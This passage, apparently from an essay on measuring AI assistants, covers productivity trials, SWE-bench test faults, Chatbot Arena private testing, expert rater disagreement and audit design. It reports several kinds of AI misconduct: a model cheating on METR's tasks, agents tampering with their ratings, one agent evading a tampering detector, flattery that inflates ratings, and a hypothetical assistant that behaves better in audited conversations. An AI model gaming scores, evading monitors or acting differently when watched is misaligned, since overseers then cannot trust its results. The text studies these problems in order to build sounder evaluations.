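METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, avoided this problem by defining the tasks in advance and measuring how long they took. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. Sixteen programmers listed tasks they needed to do on large open-source projects, where they had worked for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

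change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

| Source of the figure | Change in time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the work | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured times | +19% |

A task that would take 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, while the developers believed it took 80. Both figures use the same unit, so they can be subtracted to give a gap of 39 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the measured slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, and even at 2% the gap would be 22 points.

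The developers gave their second estimate after finishing the work, but they had done each task only once, with AI or without it, so they never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way. Their estimate also barely changed from their forecast. It may therefore reflect what they already expected of AI more than what the assistant did during the study.

The developers also supplied the measured times, by logging the minutes they spent on each task. Becker and colleagues checked these logs against screen recordings. On the tasks with recordings, the slowdown was 24% according to the logs and 25% according to the recordings. People who were badly wrong about the effect of AI could still accurately report how long they had worked. Estimating the speed-up is harder than logging time because it requires imagining the work without AI. A firm might learn more by asking recipients for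 facts, such as how long a task took, than by asking how much the assistant helped.

Even so, tasks that the developers expected to take longer usually did, and AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they had predicted the largest savings. Like inflated ratings that still rank assistants correctly, their forecasts gave some indication of where AI would help more but greatly overestimated how much it helped overall.

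Time also leaves out part of what people want from an assistant. Some developers found the work less tiring with AI, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. Someone may reasonably accept working more slowly if it takes less effort. The slowdown applies to early-2025 tools and experts working on large projects they knew well, and Becker and colleagues caution against extending it to other settings.

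### Selection in the follow-up study

METR began a larger study in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial. For those ten, AI appeared to reduce task time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, but METR (2026) considers uncertainty from chance the smaller problem.

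By then, many developers did not want to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part for that reason. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers choosier.

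Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others, so it saves 25% overall. If the developer keeps three of the five that benefit out of the study, the measured saving on the remaining seven is 100 minutes out of 700, or 14%. Randomly assigning the seven tasks cannot correct this, because the other three were excluded before assignment.

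Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran AI agents in the background while working on something else, which made it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR believes its figures probably understate the true benefit. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates a speed-up of about 20%, compared with about 6% overall in METR's data, but its author deliberately chose assumptions that favour large benefits and does not offer 20% as a best guess.

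So the developers' opinions of AI influenced the result even though nobody used them as a score. One remedy METR lists is to give every participant the same fixed tasks. That would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but the tasks would be less like their real work. METR might also pay more for shorter experiments so that fewer people drop out.

### Programmers who approved of wrong answers

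Some questions, such as whether a program meets a legal requirement, can't be scored by timing. In *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) used agreed expert judgement instead. They recruited 49 programmers and kept 34 of their conversations with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, after removing poor-quality responses. The programmers used Copilot to assess iTrust, a medical records system built for testing, against requirements drawn from American health privacy law. Copilot had to judge how fully the program met each requirement, explain why and point to the relevant code. Two experts had independently assessed the program on the same points and resolved their disagreements through discussion.

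| Part of the answer | Participants' average agreement (out of 4) | Match with the experts (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| How fully the program met the requirement | 3.27 | 0.381 |
| Reasons | 3.31 | 0.520 |
| Location of the code | 3.34 | 0.203 |

Participants gave their highest rating to the part that matched the experts least. In one case, the assistant pointed to a file for resetting passwords when the requirement was about creating them, and the participant strongly agreed with the answer.

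The first and last figures for the match are F1 scores, which fall both when the assistant gives wrong answers and when it leaves out right ones. The figure for reasons compares the assistant's text with the experts', so it is only a loose guide to whether the reasons were sound. None of the figures is a percentage of correct answers. The score for code location may be too high, since the two error measures behind it (0.151 and 0.142) would normally combine to about 0.15.

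A false positive rate would be easier to interpret. Suppose 40 of every 100 verdicts on how fully the program met a requirement were correct. Participants agreed with at least 91% of the assistant's answers. Even if they accepted all 40 correct verdicts, they must have accepted at least 51 of the 60 wrong ones, or 85%. The true number of correct verdicts could differ somewhat, but it would have to be far higher than 40 for participants to look like reliable judges.

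Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that task success did not predict satisfaction. They used *PARADISE*, a 1997 framework that predicts satisfaction from task success and other measures, such as the length of a conversation. Starting from 21 possible predictors, they removed the least significant one at a time, and task success was the last one removed (p = 0.134). With only 32 conversations, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect. In *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System*, a 1999 study of a voice system called TOOT, task success was one of the three best predictors of satisfaction. Perhaps TOOT's users could tell more easily whether they had got what they wanted.

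The remaining predictors favoured short replies, less information and more initiative from the assistant. Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues warn against training an assistant to score well on them, because that would make its wrong answers more convincing without making it more accurate.

### Passing a test without doing the task

A software test runs a program on chosen examples and checks the results. Suppose a program should charge tenants £2 for each day their rent is late, and its only test checks that it charges £20 for ten days. A program that always charges £20 will pass. More tests would catch that error, but no practical set of tests covers everything a program might have to do.

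SWE-bench Verified, a widely used measure of AI coding ability, consists of 500 problems from real open-source projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, and two sets of tests that it doesn't see then check its fix. The first set fails on the original code and should pass once the fault is fixed. The second set passes on the original code and should still pass afterward, to confirm that the fix hasn't broken anything else. OpenAI, which released this version of the benchmark in 2024, counts a problem as solved only if both sets pass.

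METR (2026) compared this standard with the judgment of project maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 fixes written by AI models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions.

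To make that allowance, METR mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted in the past. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. On average, the models' adjusted acceptance rates were 24 percentage points lower than their pass rates on the tests. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points.

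Some of the rejected fixes did not solve the problem or broke other code, despite passing both sets of tests. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. These count as successes if the task was to repair the fault, but not if it was to write code the project could use. METR points out that the models had only one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

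Tests can also fail a model that has done the task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found that at least 59.4% of the problems had faults in the tests or the description that could lead the tests to reject correct solutions.

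| Fault | Share of audited problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details that a correct fix does not need | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description does not mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests required a function with a specific name that the description didn't give, so a working fix with a differently named function failed. In another, the tests covered three faults although the description mentioned only one.

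OpenAI audited problems that a capable model kept failing, which are the most likely to have unfair tests, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. OpenAI found unfair tests in 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, and there may be more among the problems it did not audit. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid fix. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because METR did not select problems that a strong model repeatedly failed, and with only 27 problems the true rate could be as high as about 19%.

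Unfair tests lower the scores of models that have to guess the missing details, but they can reward models that have already seen the answers. SWE-bench problems come from public code, which AI firms use for training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of these, the tests required a setting that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the setting from the project's release notes. If scores rise because more answers have entered the training data, that is score inflation, even though no human rater is involved.

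OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were also broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied existing solutions from the projects' histories. Evidently, when problems come from real projects, people need to check both the question and the tests. Experts had reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release, so even careful checking evidently misses a lot.

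### How the treatment of cheating changes a score

An AI system that can act on the computer running its test may be able to interfere with the scoring system instead of doing the task. Anyone who catches a model cheating must decide how to count the attempt. METR (2026) faced this decision in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup.

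METR summarises a model's ability as a *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

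Such large differences are possible because the time horizon depends on where a model's success rate crosses 50%. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of the same length, solving three properly, failing three and cheating on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The model's time horizon is then shorter than the length of these tasks, equal to it, or longer.

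A firm that wants to know whether users got the work they asked for should count cheating as failure, as METR usually does. But this may underestimate what the model can do, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative about the model's limits. All three estimates count any cheating that METR missed as success.

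METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account before publication, though METR reports that their review did not change its conclusions.

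### When experts disagree about what is right

The experts who assessed iTrust could settle their differences by discussion. For some kinds of help, experts still disagree after discussion because they have different ideas of a good answer. The tenant's question about the law has an answer, but her lawyer and her sister might never agree on whether the money is worth a quarrel with her landlord.

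*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a Stanford study led by Kiana Jafari, found this kind of disagreement in mental health. Three psychiatrists used the same instructions and scoring guide to rate 360 AI replies to invented messages on eight qualities. Reliability, the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 that the study treats as the usual minimum. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, where mistakes matter most, and least about replies on ADHD.

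Reliability can be low just because the replies are about equally good, leaving few real differences to detect. But when the researchers interviewed the psychiatrists, each explained their ratings by a consistent view of good care. Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing* describes three such approaches. One puts safety first, another focuses on keeping the person engaged, and the third adapts to the person's culture. The researchers also polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, whose ratings were spread almost evenly.

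As with panels of AI judges, averaging reduces only the mistakes that raters make independently. When psychiatrists apply different standards, the average of a large panel approaches

w₁T₁ + w₂T₂ + w₃T₃

where each T is the reply's value under one approach and each w is the share of the panel that follows it. However many raters the firm adds, the result is still a mixture of three standards. In this invented example, three psychiatrists rate four replies to a suicidal user from 1 to 10:

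| Reply | Safety first | Engagement | Culture | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urges the user to call a crisis line now | 9 | 3 | 4 | 5.3 |
| Keeps the user talking | 3 | 9 | 5 | 5.7 |
| Asks which relatives or elders the user trusts | 4 | 5 | 9 | 6.0 |
| Does a little of each | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6.7 |

The last reply has the highest average, but it isn't any psychiatrist's first choice. Jafari warns that training on such averages means "steering your model toward no one's ideal at all". The winner also depends on which psychiatrists the firm hires. If a second safety-first psychiatrist replaced the one who considers culture, the crisis line reply would win with an average of 7.0.

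A firm might sensibly prefer a compromise that every expert finds acceptable to a reply that one expert considers dangerous. But in doing so, the firm is deciding how much weight to give each approach. The average does not show which approach is right, and a firm that calls it ground truth hides that decision from anyone who uses the score.

A larger panel can make the average look more authoritative than it is. If the Stanford figures describe single raters, the formula that Müller and colleagues used for film recommendations implies that averaging the ratings of between 7 and 30 psychiatrists would give a reliability of 0.75. That reliability would only mean that another panel with the same mix of approaches would probably produce a similar average.

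*Building Trust in Mental Health Chatbots* (2024) had three experts rate GPT-3.5's answers to 100 questions from 1 to 10. For consistency in critical situations, their average ratings were 7.2, 5.0 and 1.6, which the study combined into a mean of 4.6. Random mistakes should mostly have cancelled out over 100 answers, so differences this large suggest that the experts applied different standards. The expert who gave 1.6 also gave the highest rating of the three, 10.0, for following practice guidelines, so that expert was not simply harsher than the others.

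Some disagreements disappear when experts agree on definitions. In a pilot, *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) traced every disagreement between two raters about one safety check to two questions of definition. A clinician later settled both questions in writing.

 

Training can also reduce disagreement between raters, but only partly. In *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), an early test of ratings for chatbot conversations about suicide risk, pairs of clinicians gave the same rating only 36% to 48% of the time, depending on which quality they were rating. In the project's later study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians gave 1,350 ratings on five set qualities and disagreed 229 times. More than a quarter of those disagreements were wide, with one clinician choosing "best practice" and another "high potential for harm". *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which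 covers chatbots for adolescents, reports that practice sessions brought clinicians' ratings closer together but did not end their disagreements.

The Stanford researchers recommend modelling each approach separately and treating disagreement as a reason to involve a person. A firm comparing two assistants can also score them under each approach to see whether the disagreement affects its decision. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* used the more experienced rater's label as the reference answer whenever its two raters differed, then recalculated its conclusions with the other rater's label. If the same assistant wins under every approach, the firm can choose it without deciding which psychiatrist is right. Otherwise, the firm has to choose an approach and tell people which one it used.

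## Keeping outside ratings independent and using them to correct recipient ratings

A firm that chooses which experts rate its assistant can influence the score before anyone reads an answer. In the example with the psychiatrists, hiring a second safety-first rater was enough to change the winner. A firm can do this unintentionally. Its managers may keep renewing the contract of whichever rating company gives results they find reasonable, and that company will learn which results they prefer.

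### Auditors chosen by the companies they audit

Pollution control has the same problem, and researchers have tested a remedy there. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom they used to choose and pay themselves. They typically paid about 24,000 rupees, but the measurements for a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking them all. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, but it thought the reports so unreliable that it hardly used them.

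Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Engineering colleges that never audited these plants repeated 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
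4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept choosing their own auditors. Towards the end, the colleges ran repeat checks in both groups. The table shows how many readings for airborne particles fell just below the legal limit, where a report looks compliant but not suspiciously good.

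| | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Repeat checks just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chose its auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Researchers assigned the auditor | 39% | 14% |

Where plants chose their own auditors, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particle limit, while the repeat checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of these auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting remained, as the 39% in the table shows.

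Some audit firms worked under both systems. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so the improvement can't be due only to more honest auditors joining the new system.

Emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the comparison plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk of penalties from the regulator. Capping extreme readings from a few comparison plants lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues have reasons to think those readings were genuine. Gujarat adopted the reforms in January 2015, according to a later summary by Duflo and colleagues.

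The experiment tested the four parts only together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had a separate effect, but the researchers did not randomise the timing. The parts probably also depend on one another. Repeat checks alone would do little if auditors could still win business by being known as lenient, and a fixed fee by itself would not stop plants from choosing a lenient auditor.

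For ratings of AI help, someone outside the product team could assign conversations to raters at random, pay them the same whatever score they give, and have a second rater recheck some of the ratings. The comparison is looser for the accuracy bonus, because a second team can measure the same particles, but a second rater of the tenant's advice only adds another opinion. A bonus for matching that opinion might teach raters to guess the popular answer. It would be safer to base the bonus on cases with ground truth, as Wen and colleagues did with their reading questions and programs.

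### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Independent raters can't keep a score fair if an AI firm decides which of its results the public sees. On Chatbot Arena, visitors vote for the better of two answers to their own request. The site hides which models wrote the answers, and no AI firm chooses the visitors. The site scores each model by its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models. It found that some firms had tested many unreleased versions of a model under false names, and that the site let firms withhold the scores of versions they did not release. Meta had 27 unreleased versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 in the first three months of 2025. The researchers disclose that several of them worked at Cohere,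 which also had models on the leaderboard.

Publishing only the best of several scores inflates the published score even when the versions are equally good. Every score contains some luck, because it depends on which visitors voted. If a firm submits 27 identical copies of a model and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points above the model's true level. A 20-point lead means winning only about 53% of votes against a rival, but on a crowded leaderboard it can move a model up several places. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, they scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

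LMArena, the company that runs the site, disputed much of this. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a firm that can choose between two noisy scores will still publish the higher one. LMArena's objection to the study's simulation was stronger, because the results depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. The paper also describes the simulated gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrived.

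The two sides also disagree about whether private testing was fair. Singh and colleagues call it an undisclosed policy that favoured a few large firms. LMArena replies that it published its policy in March 2024 and that any firm could submit as many versions as the site had room for.

According to The Decoder, LMArena also argued that private testing helps firms find their best model and that optimising for millions of people's preferences is good. This is reasonable for a firm that only wants to please visitors. But if visitors prefer confident or agreeable answers, the version that wins 27 private tests may be the one best at sounding right. More votes will not remove that advantage, because it comes from visitors' preferences rather than luck.

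#### What the site changed

More votes do remove the luck if visitors cast them after the firm has made its choice. Under the rules in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), if a model was on the site before its release, Arena (the company's new name) marks its score as preliminary until enough visitors have voted on the released model. How well this works depends on what happens to the earlier votes. If Arena combined them with an equal number of new ones, half of the 20 points in the example would remain.

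A firm that gives the public early access to a model on Arena's site must also confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Singh and colleagues had complained that nothing guaranteed that the two would match. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models, and once it starts testing a released model, it will not stop the test or withhold the score.

*Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of Arena's rules, still lets firms test several unreleased versions of a model and see the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit on how many versions a firm can test at a time, for example three, and for every score to be published. Without either measure, a reader of the leaderboard can't tell whether a firm chose its model from two candidates or thirty.

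Arena's finances raise the question that the Gujarat experiment tested, whether payment from the firms being rated biases the ratings. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that the company earns money at a rate of $100 million a year by selling evaluations to AI firms and other businesses. Its customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft, according to Roof and Drew, in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. The company promised in LMArena's *New Product*, which announced the service, to evaluate every model by the same method, regardless of commercial interest. The firms do not pay the visitors who vote, and visitors don't know whose answer they are judging, so the votes are better protected than the auditors' readings were. But the company decides who may test, how often each model appears and which scores become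 public. Sales of the service began in September 2025, after the private tests that Singh and colleagues describe, so the fees can't explain those tests.

### Asking about a reply the assistant did not give

Choosing raters independently does not stop an assistant from influencing them once they are at work. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, propose a way to train a system even though its actions can alter the ratings it receives. They accept that some ratings will be wrong, and try to ensure that the error does not favour the action that caused it. Applied to an assistant, *decoupled approval* has five steps:

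1. The assistant receives a request.
2. It draws a reply at random, according to its current probabilities, and gives it.
3. It makes a second, independent draw from the same probabilities.
4. The rater scores the second reply as a response to the same request.
5. Training makes the second reply more or less likely, depending on the score. It does nothing to the first reply, unless both draws happened to be the same.

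Suppose an assistant can give a plain reply or a flattering one. In a neutral mood, the recipient would rate the plain reply 4 out of 10 and the flattering one 3. Receiving the flattering reply puts her in a good mood, which adds 2 points to whatever she rates next.

| Reply given (invented example) | Her rating of the plain reply | Her rating of the flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4 | 3 |
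| Flattering | 6 | 5 |
| Average, if the assistant gives each half the time | 5 | 4 |

Ordinary training uses only her rating of the reply she received. It compares the 4 in the first row with the 5 in the second, so it favours flattery. Decoupled approval compares the averages in the last row. The good mood has raised both averages by a point, so the plain reply keeps its real lead of one point.

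The lead does not depend on how often the assistant flatters. If p is the current probability of the plain reply, the average push that training gives towards it is proportional to

p × (1 − p) × (average rating of plain − average rating of flattering)

If the assistant flatters 90% of the time, the averages become 5.8 and 4.8, but the difference is still 1 because anything that adds the same amount to both ratings cancels out.

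The method therefore relies on the influence being equal for every reply the rater might judge. A good mood may raise all her ratings by about the same amount, but a change of belief does not. Suppose the flattering reply also convinces the recipient that its praise was accurate, and this adds 2 points to her rating of the plain reply and 5 to her rating of the flattering one. The averages are then 5 and 5.5, and training favours flattery again. The rater also has to read the reply she is scoring, which can itself persuade her. If the tenant has to judge a confident wrong answer about her rent, she is about as likely to be misled whether or not the assistant has already given her another one.

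Uesato and colleagues also assume that the rater can foresee the consequences of actions well enough to approve the right one. Recipients often can't, which is the reason for waiting until they know the outcome.

The method worked well in a simulated world that met these conditions. An agent collected apples in a building where the distance between two movable blocks represented its rating, so the agent could change its rating by pushing a block.

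| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the real task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from the switch to approval ratings, before decoupling. With approval ratings, the agent learned to take whichever action would earn the best rating now, so it had no reason to look for blocks to push later. Decoupling then removed most of the tampering with blocks it happened to pass. The two approval rows come from one family of learning algorithms and the other two rows from another. When the researchers used approval ratings in that second family, the agent tampered in 26% of episodes without decoupling and 12% with it. A neural network supplied the approval, so the experiment didn't test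 how people would cope with rating replies they never received.

### Separate raters for training and measurement

The same researchers tried a more obvious remedy, and its failure bears on how firms should use outside raters. They trained a detector to recognise tampering and tested it on an agent that had never encountered the detector. It caught all of that agent's tampering. They then trained a new agent, penalising it whenever the detector suspected tampering. That agent learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector. The first test had been fair, but its result stopped applying once training gave an agent a reason to find ways of tampering that the detector would miss.

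Raters also miss some mistakes. Suppose an assistant makes 100 kinds of mistake. The raters whose scores train it miss 10 of these, and a second group misses 10 as well, but only 2 are the same. If training removes every mistake that the first group notices, 10 kinds remain. A firm that measures its progress with the first group will then report a perfect score, even though the second group would catch 8 of the remaining 10.

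The measurement raters are a useful check only to the extent that their errors differ from those of the training raters. Two AI judges may share so many errors that one is a poor check on the other, and two groups of people with the same instructions and the same three-minute limit may not be much better. The measurement raters should ideally have something the training raters lack, such as more time, relevant expertise or knowledge of the outcome.

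Keeping the groups apart also means limiting how often the firm consults its measurement raters. If it shows them ten versions and releases the one they like best, it has started to select for flaws they miss, as Meta could with visitors to Chatbot Arena. To get an unbiased final score, it would then need new raters and new conversations.

Chatbot Arena's data can be used to train models as well as test them, because LMArena, the company that runs it, shares conversations with the firms whose models it tests. Singh and colleagues examined the effect by training versions of a model on different mixtures of data. Increasing the share of Arena conversations from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar requests, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model gained little on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so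 the result does not show that a model would gain as much with real visitors. Still, training on data like a test's can produce a large gain on that test without a similar gain elsewhere.

### Correcting recipients' ratings with an audit sample

Good measurement raters are expensive, and a firm may be able to afford only a few hundred of their judgements. It may also have a very large number of recipients' ratings, which cost almost nothing but may be inflated. It can combine the two by having outside raters judge a random audit sample of the conversations that recipients have rated, on the same scale and without seeing the recipient's rating:

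corrected mean = mean recipient rating over all cases + mean of (outside rating − recipient rating) over the audited cases

Suppose 100,000 recipients give an average rating of 4.2 out of 5. The firm audits 400 of their conversations, and the outside raters score them 0.6 points lower on average than the recipients did. The corrected mean is 4.2 − 0.6 = 3.6.

The precision of the corrected average depends mostly on how much the 400 differences vary. If they have a standard deviation of 1.0, the standard error is 1.0 / √400 = 0.05, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 3.5 to 3.7. The recipients' average is based on 100,000 ratings, so its standard error is only about 0.003.

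The 3.6 is an estimate of what these outside raters would have given all 100,000 conversations. It still contains their errors, including any they share with the recipients. If one strict person rated all 400, that person's strictness biases the 3.6 too, and the standard error doesn't reflect it. Spreading the audits over many raters reduces this risk.

The estimate also covers only conversations that recipients chose to rate. To cover the rest, the firm could have an AI judge score every conversation and use those scores in place of the recipients' ratings. The audit would then correct the judge's average leniency in the same way.

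#### A separate audit for each model

A correction that is right for one model may be wrong for another. Suppose a new version of the assistant is more flattering and less accurate:

| (Invented example) | Recipients' average | Average difference in its own audit | Corrected mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 4.2 | −0.6 | 3.6 |
| New version | 4.4 | −1.0 | 3.4 |

If the firm saved money by applying the old version's correction of −0.6 to the new one, it would get 3.8 and conclude that the assistant had improved. With 400 audits for each version and the same spread of differences, the 0.2 gap between the corrected means has a standard error of about 0.07, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. An update that changes how the assistant talks to people therefore needs a new audit, even if it changes nothing else.

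#### Hiding the audit from the assistant

The correction assumes that the assistant behaves the same way in audited conversations as in all the others. If it could recognise the 400 audited conversations and flattered people only in the rest, the outside raters might score the 400 just 0.1 points lower than the recipients did. The corrected mean would then be 4.1 when it should be 3.6, and no statistical test on the 400 would reveal the error.

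The Gujarat experiment had a weakness of this kind, because auditors arranged their visits in advance and a plant could switch on its filters for the day. The repeat checks were unannounced. A firm can do better by choosing which conversations to audit only after they have ended and the recipients have rated them, since nothing in a conversation can then indicate whether anyone will audit it. Test accounts and specially written requests don't offer this protection, because a model may learn to recognise them.

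#### When recipients' ratings add only noise

The firm could also ignore the recipients and average the 400 outside ratings. This average would be just as free of the recipients' bias, so the 100,000 recipient ratings are worth using only if they make the estimate more precise. That depends on how closely they correlate with the outside ratings. The table assumes that both kinds of rating have a standard deviation of 1.0, so the audit alone has a standard error of 0.050.

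| Correlation between recipients' and outside ratings | Standard error of the corrected mean | Standard error with the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.071 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.043 |
| 0.8 | 0.032 | 0.030 |

With a correlation of 0.8, the audit would need 1,000 cases to reach the same precision without the recipients' ratings. With no correlation, the recipients' ratings make the estimate worse, because subtracting an unrelated number from each outside rating only adds noise. This could easily happen, since immediate ratings of the deceptive assistant in the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues had no significant relationship with how much people had gained.

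The last column shows how to avoid the problem. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version of the correction that multiplies every cheap rating by a weight λ:

corrected mean = λ × mean recipient rating over all cases + mean of (outside rating − λ × recipient rating) over the audited cases

A weight of 1 gives the simple correction, and a weight of 0 gives the audit alone. Any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, and the best weight never makes it noisier than the audit alone. In this example, the best weight is almost equal to the correlation. The firm has to estimate the best weight, ideally from an earlier audit.

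#### The general method

These formulas are cases of *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed in a 2023 paper of the same name for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many predictions from a machine-learning model. The method calculates a result from the predictions as if they were true, uses the careful measurements to estimate how far errors in the predictions have shifted that result, and then removes the shift. For a simple average, survey statisticians have long used the same calculation, which they call the *difference estimator*. Here the recipient's rating serves as the prediction. The confidence interval is valid even if the ratings are inaccurate, but more accurate ratings make it narrower.

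Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to medians, other percentiles and regression. A firm could use it to estimate the score that the worst tenth of conversations fall below. An audit of this size can't reliably detect much rarer harm. If one conversation in 1,000 causes serious harm, a random sample of 400 will include none of them about two-thirds of the time.

The firm could audit suspicious conversations more heavily. Suppose an AI judge flags 2,000 of the 100,000, and experts who read 200 of those find serious harm in 30. That implies about 300 harmful conversations among the flagged ones. The experts also read 200 of the other 98,000 and find no harm, but that result is compatible with a harm rate of up to about 1.5%, or nearly 1,500 more harmful conversations that the judge did not flag.
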